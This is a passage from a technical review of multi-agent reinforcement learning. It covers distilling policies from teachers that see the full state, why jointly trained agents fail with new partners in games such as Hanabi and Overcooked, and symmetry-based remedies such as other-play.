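which is the average probability that the most likely state is the wrong one. Consider a student that draws a state at random from $\Pr(s \mid h_t)$ and acts as the teacher would in it. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, this student earns at most $2\sum_t \varepsilon_t$ less than the teacher. In the example with A, B and C, the decodability error is ½, so the bound allows a loss of 1, and the actual loss is 0.5.

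Reinforcement learning without the state can work from a short window of observations as long as older ones add little, even if the state remains uncertain. Song and colleagues found that the choice between this method and distillation depends on how random the dynamics are. When the dynamics are predictable, one clear observation can determine the state for many steps, and distillation is competitive. Random dynamics add new uncertainty at every step, which can leave the student with an error that no amount of training removes. In tests with a running walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid, distillation became less competitive as motor noise increased.

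In the same experiments, the best teacher was not always the one trained in the target environment. Training the teacher with extra motor noise sometimes produced a better student, probably because such a teacher acts similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses those states does less harm. Partners that vary their behaviour could affect a student much as motor noise does, but these experiments did not test that because they all involved a single agent.

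### Teachers for a whole team

In a team, copying can also break up joint choices. Suppose a teacher in Dec-Tiger controls both agents and sees where the tiger is. It opens the safe door with both agents at once and earns 20. Two students that copy it never learn to listen, because the teacher has no reason to, and each opens a door at random. Their expected reward is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 20 + \tfrac14 \cdot (-50) + \tfrac12 \cdot (-100) = -57.5$$

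Song and colleagues call this lack of information gathering distillation's most notable failure. In this example, though, most of the damage comes from the students choosing separately. If they followed the same coin toss, they would always open the same door and average −15.

Some methods copy the teacher's values instead of its actions. In *CTDS* (2022), the teacher uses the global observation to divide the team's reward into a value for each agent's actions, and the student learns to predict those values from local observations. The method learned faster than recent alternatives and reached better final performance. Copying values can avoid the mistake in the example with A, B and C, because a student that learns the average of the teacher's values rates A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.8, and so picks C.

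Averaged values still mislead a student that needs to gather information. Suppose the agents in Dec-Tiger could also wait and lose 1 point. For a teacher that sees the tiger, waiting is worth 19 points and listening 18, because the teacher can collect the 20 points at the next step either way. A student that learned these values would wait forever instead of listening to find out where the tiger is.

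Cai and colleagues extend their guarantee for distillation to several agents, each with its own reward. Their teacher is an approximate equilibrium, a joint policy under which no agent can gain much by changing only its own behaviour. If every agent can identify the state from its own information, the students can reproduce the equilibrium to any desired accuracy with polynomial data and computing time. The students' records must stay accurate even when one agent departs from the teacher's policy, because the guarantee concerns such departures. The algorithm therefore lets each agent explore in turn while the others follow the teacher.

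Cai and colleagues prove that computing even a weaker kind of equilibrium is still PSPACE-hard when the agents could identify the state by pooling what they know, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Seeing the state during training does not remove this difficulty. An equilibrium can also be a poor result for a team. In the Climb Game, both agents playing $u_2$ is an equilibrium worth 7, although the best joint action is worth 11.

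The guarantee also requires the agents to share information while they act. Given what they share, the probabilities of the state and of everyone's private information must not depend on the policies the agents have followed so far. This condition holds, for example, if all agents share their past observations and actions with a delay of one step, so that only the latest observation is private. It can also hold with longer delays in special cases, such as when the delayed observations come from an agent whose actions do not affect the state. Both examples assume that delays are fixed and no messages are lost. Agents that act on separate local histories, as in the usual Dec-POMDP, generally do not meet the condition, so most CTDE methods cannot rely on the guarantee.

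### Global and team information as a direct input

Other policies take global or team information as an input at every step and never learn to do without it. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation* (Nayak, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared several inputs in a navigation task with three agents and three obstacles. With local information, an agent received its own position and velocity and the direction to its goal. With global information, it also received the relative positions of everything else. A neighbourhood version limited these to at most one, three or five objects within a certain distance and filled any empty places with zeros.

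A recurrent version of MAPPO learned much better policies from the global input than from any other. Even the neighbourhood input with room for all five other objects led to much worse policies. Nayak and colleagues attribute this to entries that switch between real positions and zeros as objects move in and out of range. The zeros are also ambiguous, because a relative position of zero could mean that an object is exactly where the agent is. The experiment trained a separate policy for each input, so it shows how useful the global positions were for learning, but not how a policy trained with them would behave without them.

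The length of the global input also depends on the number of objects, so the resulting policy cannot run with a different number. Nayak and colleagues' method, InforMARL, represents nearby objects as a graph and combines their information into an input of fixed length. With ten agents, all of them reached their goals in every test episode under InforMARL, compared with 79% of episodes under recurrent MAPPO with global information. When trained with three agents and tested with fifteen, InforMARL still succeeded in every episode, although collisions per agent rose from 0.40 to 1.28.

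InforMARL still needs outside information, because neighbouring agents exchange messages during execution. Agents that depend on messages can perform worse when communication is limited or corrupted. In *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agents that coordinate by messages at a simple traffic junction. With unrestricted communication, the agents succeeded almost every time. Limiting the bandwidth reduced their performance by about 10 to 30%, and corrupting the messages reduced it by about 60%.

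Information can also fail to help when agents still have it. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) told agents about their teammates' capabilities and then tested them in new teams. In one game, four predators could catch a prey only if their combined strength matched its health, and the whole team lost points for a failed attempt. Knowing the teammates' strengths helped in new combinations of familiar predators, especially with QMIX and with VDN, a simpler method that adds up local values. When the new teams also included predators with unfamiliar strengths, agents without this information did slightly better.

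In StarCraft, information about each unit's health or accuracy generally helped the agents. Labels for the type of unit helped little in harder tests that mixed types in new ways. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the agents had not learned what the labels meant for the game. The policies received the input, but its values or combinations were new, and the policies could not reliably interpret them.

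Mahajan and colleagues also bound the loss from misjudging capabilities, assuming that agents see the full state and that rewards and dynamics depend linearly on the capabilities. The loss grows at most in proportion to the largest error, but the constant can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is uninformative even for an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it is at least as large as the best return the agents expect from their estimates.

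### Learning to do without

One remedy is to train the agent to estimate the state instead of copying a policy that sees it. The simulator provides the true state as the correct answer for each history, and the agent learns a belief $b(s \mid h)$, the probability of each state given what it has experienced. A belief does not by itself fix the problem with distillation. In the example with A, B and C, an agent that draws a state from a perfect belief and copies the teacher still earns 0.5. Cai and colleagues instead use the belief to average the values of a history-state critic:

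$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\, \exp\Big(\eta \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, Q(z, s, a)\Big)$$

Here $z$ is a window of recent observations and actions, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so the policy shifts towards C.

This method can learn a nearly optimal policy from a polynomial number of episodes, as long as the observations are informative enough, but its computing time still grows faster than any polynomial. An average error of $\epsilon_b$ in the belief can reduce performance by on the order of $\mathcal{H}^2\epsilon_b$, so errors matter more in long episodes. The proof requires a window that grows as $1/\kappa^4$, where $\kappa$ measures how informative the observations are, so halving $\kappa$ makes the window about sixteen times longer.

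In a team, an agent's best action also depends on what its partners have seen. The multi-agent version therefore estimates everyone's private information along with the state, and again relies on the agents sharing information. Cai and colleagues tested their single-agent algorithms only on problems with two or three states, and expect scaling them up to take considerable engineering.

A simpler idea is to hide the privileged input at random during training, so that the policy also learns to act without it. In the example with A, B and C, a policy trained for reward would learn to play A or B when it sees the state and C when it does not. The policy needs a separate signal that the input is missing, because a zero could also be a real value.

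It also matters whether training hides the state for single steps or for whole episodes. Suppose the agent can wait, each step of waiting reduces its reward by 0.05, and training hides the state with probability ½ at each step. Waiting until the state reappears takes two steps on average and earns 1 − 2 · 0.05 = 0.9, more than the 0.8 from playing C. The policy therefore learns to wait, and in deployment it waits for an input that never comes. Hiding the state for whole episodes avoids this. In a team, training needs to hide the state from all agents at once, because otherwise an agent may learn to follow a partner that can still see it.

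Privileged data can also shape what a policy learns to notice without ever becoming one of its inputs. Lee and colleagues train an encoder that turns an agent's local observation into an internal representation $z_i$. During training, one additional network tries to reconstruct the privileged state from $z_i$, and another tries to reconstruct the messages that a communication module exchanges between the agents. Their errors are added to the usual policy loss:

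$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_W \lVert D_W(z_i) - s_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_I \lVert D_I(z_i) - m_i \rVert^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the privileged state, $m_i$ is the message, and $D_W$ and $D_I$ are the two reconstruction networks. The agents use neither these networks nor messages in deployment, although another version keeps the messages.

Lee and colleagues compared both versions with four other methods on ten simulated driving and robotics tasks, using four training runs per method. The two versions had the two highest average rewards on every task. In a task where two four-legged robots pass through a narrow gate, the version without messages succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 57% for the best alternative. The two versions did not lead on every other measure, since plain MAPPO had a slightly higher success rate than the version without messages at a driving intersection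 (97.7% against 97.1%).

In a simulated car park, Lee and colleagues gradually reduced the number of other vehicles each agent could detect. Even when agents could detect no other vehicles, the version without messages still succeeded in about half of cases or more. Two of the alternatives lost roughly twice as much performance. Removing the state reconstruction lowered performance on most tasks, but the method often remained competitive without it, so only part of its advantage comes from the privileged data.

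Reconstruction cannot recover information that the agent's input does not contain. Lee and colleagues' encoder takes the current observation as input, so it can't use anything the agent saw only earlier. Minimising squared error also pushes the reconstruction towards the average of all possible states. If a car is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, the best reconstruction puts it in the middle, where it never is. The policy has to learn from the rest of the training that the car could be on either side.

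## Why do agents trained together fail with strangers?

A policy can fail with a new partner even if it uses only local information and learned from an unbiased critic, because training rewarded it only for what it achieved with one particular partner or team.

### How chance picks a convention

Training with a single partner would matter less if every game had a single best way to play, but many have several. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give an example in which two players each choose one of three actions, once, and share the reward:

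| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y | Player 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: X** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player 1: Y** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 1: Z** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Like the two sides of the robots' corridor, X and Y each work only if both players choose the same one. If half of all training runs end in X and half in Y, the average cross-play score is 0. Players who always chose Z would earn 1 with anybody, but self-play doesn't favor Z because players who match on X or Y earn 2.

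The payoffs also show how a pair can drift into one of the two conventions. Suppose the partner currently plays the three actions with probabilities $p_X$, $p_Y$ and $p_Z$. Z always pays 1, and X pays $2p_X - 2p_Y + p_Z$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, X is better than Z exactly when

$$p_X > 3p_Y$$

Z is the best action at the start, when both players choose at random. But the players learn from random samples, which upset the balance between X and Y. Once one player chooses X more than three times as often as Y, X becomes the other's best choice, and each player's shift towards X makes it more attractive to the other. With different random numbers, the same thing would have happened with Y.

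How often such accidents happen depends partly on the training settings. Much of the evidence about play with strangers comes from independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent learns separately with proximal policy optimisation, a standard actor-critic method. PPO usually includes a bonus for unpredictable actions. In the card game Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues increased the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, which raised IPPO's average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 out of 25, while self-play stayed at about 24.5.

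### Histories that only a stranger would produce

An agent can also fail with a stranger when there is no convention to disagree about. The gradient for agent 1 adds up contributions from all its local histories, each weighted by how often the agent reaches it:

$$\nabla_{\psi_1} J = \sum_{h_1} d_{\pi_1, \pi_2}(h_1) \sum_{a_1} Q_1^\pi(h_1, a_1)\, \nabla_{\psi_1} \pi_1(a_1 \mid h_1)$$

The weight $d_{\pi_1, \pi_2}(h_1)$ depends on both policies. If the training partner's actions never lead to a particular history, its weight is zero, and training does nothing to improve the agent's behaviour there. A neural network will still produce an action, based on what it learned in similar situations, but the agent never tried that action there during training. A stranger may bring the agent to this history within a few steps.

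The Button Game in *OvercookedV2* isolates this problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is even for one animal and odd for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, and the team gains 10 points if he is right or loses 10 if he is wrong. Bob could be right every time with any Alice by checking whether the number is odd or even.

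Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, most of the Bobs failed with unfamiliar Alices. A Bob whose partner always presses the same button sees only two of the bulbs in training and never learns what the others mean. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all of those Alices. Practice in unfamiliar situations is all Bob needs in the Button Game, but no amount of it would tell a player in the X and Y game which action a stranger will choose.

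### A prediction game that agents can win blind

The Prediction Game of Tessera and colleagues shows how completely a team can rely on convention instead of observation. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the actions of the other three. It sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. The shared reward rises with the accuracy of everyone's predictions.

Agents can do well by watching the others and working out what they will do next. They can also make themselves easy to predict, because the actions have no value of their own. If every agent always repeats one action and the others always predict it, the team earns the full reward without observing anything. With four agents and four possible actions, there are $4^4 = 256$ equally good arrangements of this kind.

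Tessera and colleagues trained teams of four IPPO agents, some with recurrent networks, which have memory, and some with memoryless networks. They also trained "blind" agents that received no observations, not even their own past actions. After training, they replaced two members of each team with fixed partners that cycled through the actions, repeating each one a set number of times and starting each episode at a random point in the cycle.

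| Agents | With training partners | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, memoryless | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents came within about a point of the best sighted team, so most of that team's score did not require observations. With new, fixed partners, a sighted agent could have watched them and adjusted its predictions, but the sighted recurrent agents scored only slightly higher than the blind ones, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (4.41 to 5.20 against 4.18 to 4.95). The sighted memoryless agents had the lowest average.

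The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The reward counts the predictions of all four agents, but Tessera and colleagues give a formula only for the fixed partners' actions, not for their predictions. If the fixed partners predict badly, the highest score the team could reach also falls, so part of the drop would have nothing to do with conventions. The comparison with the blind agents avoids this problem because all four types of team received the same kind of partner.

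Tessera and colleagues next trained new agents from the start alongside two fixed partners, which repeated a cycle of actions. The partners did not learn, and their starting point in the cycle changed between episodes, so a learner could no longer make them predictable by agreement. This time the recurrent agents learned to predict them, the memoryless agents did worse, and the blind agents failed. The cycles explain this order. Suppose a partner plays the cycle 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. An agent that remembers only the last action does best by predicting a repeat, which is right two times out of three. An agent that counts the repeats can be right every time after the first step, and a blind agent cannot know where the cycle began.

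Both experiments used the same learning algorithm and types of network, so the first teams were capable of paying attention to their partners. They ignored them because the task rewarded a shortcut that was easier to learn. Tessera and colleagues conclude that a benchmark which allows this is at fault, and that researchers should design tasks that agents can solve only by observing and remembering. This is a good argument about benchmarks, but it is less useful to a developer whose real task allows conventions. The second experiment also trained and scored the agents with the same two partners, so it shows that agents can learn to track those partners but doesn't show whether they could track a stranger with a different cycle.

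The shortcut also works in a benchmark that wasn't built to expose it. In MaBrax, a set of simulated robots, a different agent controls each part of the body and normally observes its own joints and those of its neighbours. Tessera and colleagues found that blind agents still earned substantial rewards in several of these tasks, even without a clock to time their movements. A good MaBrax score is therefore weak evidence that the agents respond to one another. In a StarCraft-style game with random starting positions, however, recurrent policies beat memoryless ones by a large margin, which suggests that those agents use what they saw earlier.

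### What happened when the partner was a person

People are a demanding test for agents trained together because they do not follow conventions that two programs settled on in a simulator. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) was an early study that used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. The five kitchen layouts made coordination difficult in different ways, for example with narrow corridors where the cooks could block each other.

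Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each layout, split them in half, and trained a network on each half to imitate human play. One imitator served as a training partner, and the other, the "proxy human", was held out for testing. They compared agents trained in self-play, agents trained in a population of three, and agents that moved from self-play to training with the first imitator.

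The self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The proxy's mistakes explain only part of the drop, since an agent trained directly with the proxy did far better. Agents trained with the imitator came closer to that level than the self-play and population agents did. This comparison favours them somewhat, because the imitator and the proxy learned by the same method and probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

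A test with 60 people recruited online corrects for this. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent. Agents trained with the human imitator scored higher than both the self-play agents and the population agents in three layouts, and about the same as the better of those in the other two. Overall, they did significantly better than the self-play agents (p = .01) and the population agents (p < .01).

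The result is weaker than these figures suggest. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The p-value for the overall effect of agent type, recalculated from the printed F statistics, rises from about .002 to about .02. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller than in simulation because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the proxy could not do.

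Some of the observed failures resemble the X and Y game. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would go in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Others resemble the Button Game. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agents stood waiting for soup from the top one.

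### How much comes from missing practice?

Carroll and colleagues doubted that training with an imitator helps only because its erratic play exposes the agent to more situations. Their doubt came partly from a test with a planning program, which computes a new, nearly optimal joint plan after every move and so doesn't need to have practised a situation. In the two layouts where they could run it, the planner still did much worse with the proxy human than with itself, largely because its plans relied on the partner moving as efficiently as it did.

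Gessler and colleagues later tested the effect of practice. They let ten self-play agents play one another, saved every tenth state, and started new training episodes from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so agents from different runs could not develop a convention together. The table shows average scores for the original training and the gap that remained after training with the saved states.

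| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap with saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Practice removed about 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, where agents have to agree on a direction around the kitchen. Lack of practice is therefore a large part of the problem in Overcooked, but large gaps of 71 and 44 points remain. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents later used as test partners, so the method may help less with a partner from outside the group.

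Cross-play between runs of one method can miss failures that a human partner exposes quickly, so the agents in the first two layouts may still fail with some partners. The cross-play gap is zero in Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen with two pots. One likely reason is that agents trained in the same way all find much the same strategy, so their partners never do anything unfamiliar. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published, the agents stopped making progress if a person left plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout.

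### A team that coped with a replacement

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) reports a case where a new partner made little difference. In the game HeMAC, two drones chase moving targets with the help of two observers. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too. LeRoy and Kolb trained IPPO agents in the usual way, then replaced one of the four policies in each test episode with one trained separately using a different algorithm, DDQN.

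They also tested a method of their own, rotating policy training, which is meant to prevent agents from relying on particular partners. Every position in the team has a pool $\mathcal{P}$ of three policies that learn by different algorithms, and each training episode draws one policy for each position. A policy therefore learns to maximise its average return over many combinations of partners:

$$\max_{\psi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i} \sim \mathcal{P}_{-i}}\big[\,J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\,\big]$$

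This needs three times as many training steps, because only one of the three policies for each position learns in any episode.

The IPPO team averaged 125 points with its training partners and 129 with the replacement. The rotating method averaged 153 with its training partners and 175 with the replacement. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that IPPO had learned general coordination, and that the rotating method was not significantly better. They suggest that because an agent's partners change their behavior as they learn, the agent is already kept from relying on conventions that work only with them.

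The data support little of this. The standard deviations, 154 points for IPPO with the replacement and 180 for the rotating method, are larger than the averages. LeRoy and Kolb infer from the overlap between these ranges that the 45-point difference is not significant, but standard deviations measure the spread of the scores, not the uncertainty of their averages. If these standard deviations are for single episodes, a little over 100 episodes per method would be enough for a difference of this size to be significant at the usual 5% level, but LeRoy and Kolb do not give the number of episodes or training runs. Their third method, which made agents in the same role share one network, scored close to zero with or without the replacement. It never learned the game, so its low score with a new partner is not evidence of overfitting.

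Their explanation also conflicts with the Prediction Game, where IPPO agents with separate networks developed fragile conventions even though their partners changed throughout training too. The same is true of the IPPO agents in Hanabi that scored 15.45 in cross-play. Changing partners may discourage a convention while the team is still learning, but they don't prevent one from forming as the policies settle.

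The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. In the Prediction Game, the reward depends entirely on what the partners do, and any pattern of actions works equally well if everyone knows it. In HeMAC, the targets largely determine what a good move is. A drone should chase a target regardless of which agent spotted it, and the game shares sightings automatically, so the observer and the drone do not need a shared code. Their roles are also fixed in advance, so less is settled by chance.

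Tessera and colleagues replaced half the team with scripted partners that did not try to earn the reward, while LeRoy and Kolb replaced a quarter of the team with a policy trained to play the same game. That policy probably behaves much like a competent IPPO agent, and the two agents in a HeMAC team that share a role can partly make up for each other's mistakes. A good test of the claim that IPPO learns the game would replace more of the team and include partners with unusual but competent strategies.

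### Does a centralised critic make it better or worse?

Theory gives little support to the idea that a critic that sees the whole team ties the agents more closely to one another, or helps them learn what matters in the game. The centralised and decentralised history critics that Lyu and colleagues compared give the actor the same gradient on average. Both estimate returns for the current team only, so neither contains information about how an action would work with a stranger. The centralised critic's noisier updates could upset the balance between conventions X and Y sooner, but that is a conjecture, and both conventions would still be equally good for the pair.

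Direct evidence on centralised critics is scarce. Tessera and colleagues tested only IPPO and propose testing methods with centralised critics next. The closest comparison is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Centralized Critics in Collaborative Environments* (Mija, 2022). Mija trained Overcooked agents in self-play, with and without a centralised critic, and then paired them with an agent that imitates human play. In three layouts, both types did considerably worse with the imitator than with their training partners, and the drops were similar. The agents with the centralised critic did slightly better in the two layouts where cooks easily collide and slightly worse in the third. They also learned about twice as fast.

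This is a student project with three training runs per layout, and the small differences could easily be chance. The two types of agent also had different network architectures, so the critic was not the only difference between them. Mija describes the combined observations and actions as an input to the policy in one passage and to the critic in another, so there is some doubt about what the experiment compared. Players can also see the full state of the game in this version of Overcooked, so a centralised critic gains little information beyond the partner's current action. The result could be different in a game with hidden information, where agents need conventions to tell each other what they know.

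## What happens when the assumed symmetries are wrong or not enough?

Agents trained in separate pairs often clash when they are matched with new partners, because each pair has settled by chance on one of several interchangeable options. Developers can train agents not to rely on such choices, but this works only if the developers know which options are interchangeable and the game contains something else for the agents to agree on.

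### The odd lever

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* explains the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they pull the same lever: 1 point for any of the first nine, or 0.9 for the tenth. Pairs trained in self-play settle on one of the nine because it scores higher. When agents from different training runs are paired, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

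The rules don't distinguish the nine levers from one another, so strangers who aim for the full point can do no better than a one-in-nine chance of matching, or about 0.11 points on average. The tenth lever is the only one both players can single out, and two players who realise this score 0.9 every time. It would still be the better choice if it were worth only 0.12.

The argument for pulling the odd lever depends on the partner reasoning the same way. A player who pulls it earns nothing when paired with a self-play agent, which never pulls that lever. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would instead pull one of the other nine at random.

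### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-play turns this reasoning into a training objective. Let $\Phi$ be the set of the game's symmetries. In each training episode, the agent plays with a version of its partner that a randomly chosen symmetry has relabelled:

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\,J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\,\big]$$

In the lever game, the symmetries are the ways of shuffling the nine levers that pay the same. A pair that always pulls lever 3 scores 1 in self-play, but its other-play score is 1/9, because the relabelled partner pulls each of the nine equally often. Relabelling never moves the tenth lever, so a pair that always pulls it still scores 0.9.

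At the start of each episode, the software draws a separate relabelling for each agent, and each agent sees and acts in its own relabelled version of the game. The separation matters because if both agents saw the levers in the same shuffled order, they could always pull whichever of the nine came first and match every time without giving up their convention.

The main test was Hanabi, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The team builds a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for up to 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. The colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries, but the numbers are not, because players must play them in order.

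The table shows average scores for 12 agents per method, from four network designs with three seeds per design. SAD was the leading self-play method for Hanabi at the time. AUX is an extra training task in which the network predicts whether the player's own cards are playable or safe to discard.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
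| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score about sixfold while barely lowering the self-play score. The additional task alone raised the cross-play score even more, although it has nothing to do with symmetries. The paper attributes this to the task encouraging agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. Other-play agents from different runs cooperated almost perfectly with the simplest networks, but less well with larger ones.

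Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the other-play agent did better 15 times, worse three times and equally well twice (p = .004). The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seed, so a high cross-play score did not guarantee good results with people.

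### Developers have to know the symmetries and agree on them

The developers supply the list of symmetries, and mistakes in it can lower their agents' scores, as the lever game shows. A developer who overlooks that the nine levers are interchangeable gets a self-play agent, which scores nothing with a partner who pulls the odd lever. If both developers wrongly treat all ten levers as interchangeable, their agents choose among all ten at random and average 0.099.

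Measurement errors can also hide a real symmetry. Suppose each developer estimates the nine payoffs separately and gets values slightly above or below 1. No two levers now have exactly the same estimated payoff, so other-play has no symmetric levers to relabel, and each agent pulls the lever with the highest payoff in its own simulator.

People's habits can also break a symmetry that exists in the game. A corridor may look the same on both sides, but people in many places habitually keep to one side. A robot trained with left and right swapped at random can't make use of that habit.

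The colours in Hanabi are an obvious symmetry, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that finding all the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is, in general, as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. No known algorithm always does this in polynomial time.

An incomplete list of symmetries may explain why two results in OvercookedV2, where only one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it, differ so much. Gessler and colleagues originally reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play with the two recipe ingredients swapped at random. Benintendi and colleagues reached 116.8 with the same swaps, and attribute the gain to showing each agent a view centred on itself instead of a fixed map of the kitchen. With the fixed map, agents developed conventions tied to particular places, which swapping ingredients does not prevent.

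### Learning the symmetries from experience

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) let each agent learn its own list of symmetries. They also broaden the definition to include any transformation that turns optimal self-play policies into other optimal ones, even if it doesn't leave every transition and reward unchanged, as an ordinary symmetry must.

Suppose matching on one action earns 1 point immediately, while matching on another earns 1 point a step later. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't a symmetry of the game. But both conventions earn 1 point in total, and an unfamiliar partner could have learned either, so it makes sense to prepare for both.

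To find such relabellings, an agent trains a pool $\Pi'$ of self-play policies and freezes them. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a relabelling to preserve as much of their return as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \Pi'}\big[\,J(\phi_\theta(\pi))\,\big]$$

In Hanabi, the search picks two actions to swap and trains a network to relabel the observations to match. The frozen policies have to try every action occasionally, or the relabelling would be unconstrained in situations they never reach. The agent keeps the relabellings that work best and uses them for other-play.

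Muglich and colleagues compared groups of five agents in Hanabi, each based on IPPO.

| Method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| IPPO + other-play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| IPPO + other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Eleven learned relabellings raised cross-play scores far more than the 120 true symmetries did, but the baseline was weak. With Forkel and colleagues' larger bonus for unpredictable actions, IPPO alone scored higher in cross-play than any of these groups, so the comparison does not show that IPPO needs the learned symmetries.

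The OvercookedV2 result is much less encouraging. The learned symmetries raised cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. Muglich and colleagues stress that the gap between the two scores shrank, but almost all of the reduction came from agents getting worse with their own partners.

The method learns the game's symmetries from a pool of policies, so it doesn't need to know them in advance. If the pool contains only some of the conventions that strangers might use, the agent may be unprepared for the rest.

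### Two best policies that clash

Even a complete and correct list of symmetries may not be enough. The original paper argued that other-play is the best method two designers can choose if they share no labels. Its proof assumes that the objective has only one best policy, but Treutlein and colleagues found a game in which it has two best policies.

Two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. Without labels, they can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they have a lever in common and can coordinate on it. They can both repeat their choice or both switch, and each plan guarantees a match. If they do not match, they have to choose at random again. The expected return is the same for both plans:

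$$\underbrace{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1)}_{\text{round 1}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0}_{\text{round 2}} = \tfrac12$$

But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail after a successful first round, and the expected return falls to −½. If each designer's agent settled on one of the two plans at random, the average return would be 0.

To analyse such cases, Treutlein and colleagues define a label-free coordination game. Each designer receives the same game $D$ with randomly changed labels, $f_k(D)$, and applies the same learning method $\sigma$ to it. The resulting policies, translated back to the original labels, then play together:

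$$U(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{f_1, f_2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(k)} \sim \sigma(f_k(D))}\Big[\,J\big(f_1^{-1}(\pi^{(1)}_1),\, f_2^{-1}(\pi^{(2)}_2)\big)\Big]$$

The best learning method maximises $U$. A method that sometimes learns to repeat and sometimes to switch maximises the other-play objective but not $U$.

Treutlein and colleagues fix this by adding a rule for breaking ties between other-play policies. Each designer trains up to 32 of these policies and records how they play. The software replaces the labels in each record with numbers in order of first appearance, so "left, left, right" and "right, right, left" both become "0, 0, 1". Every designer then uses the same neural network, with fixed random weights, to turn each record into a single number, and keeps the policy whose records have the highest average. This method is provably optimal in the label-free game and came close to the best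 possible cross-play score in experiments.

Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider using a random network an unsatisfactory answer, because the network is itself an arbitrary convention, and designers who can agree on one could agree on many other things. They suggest that a natural preference for simple plans could justify repeating a successful choice.

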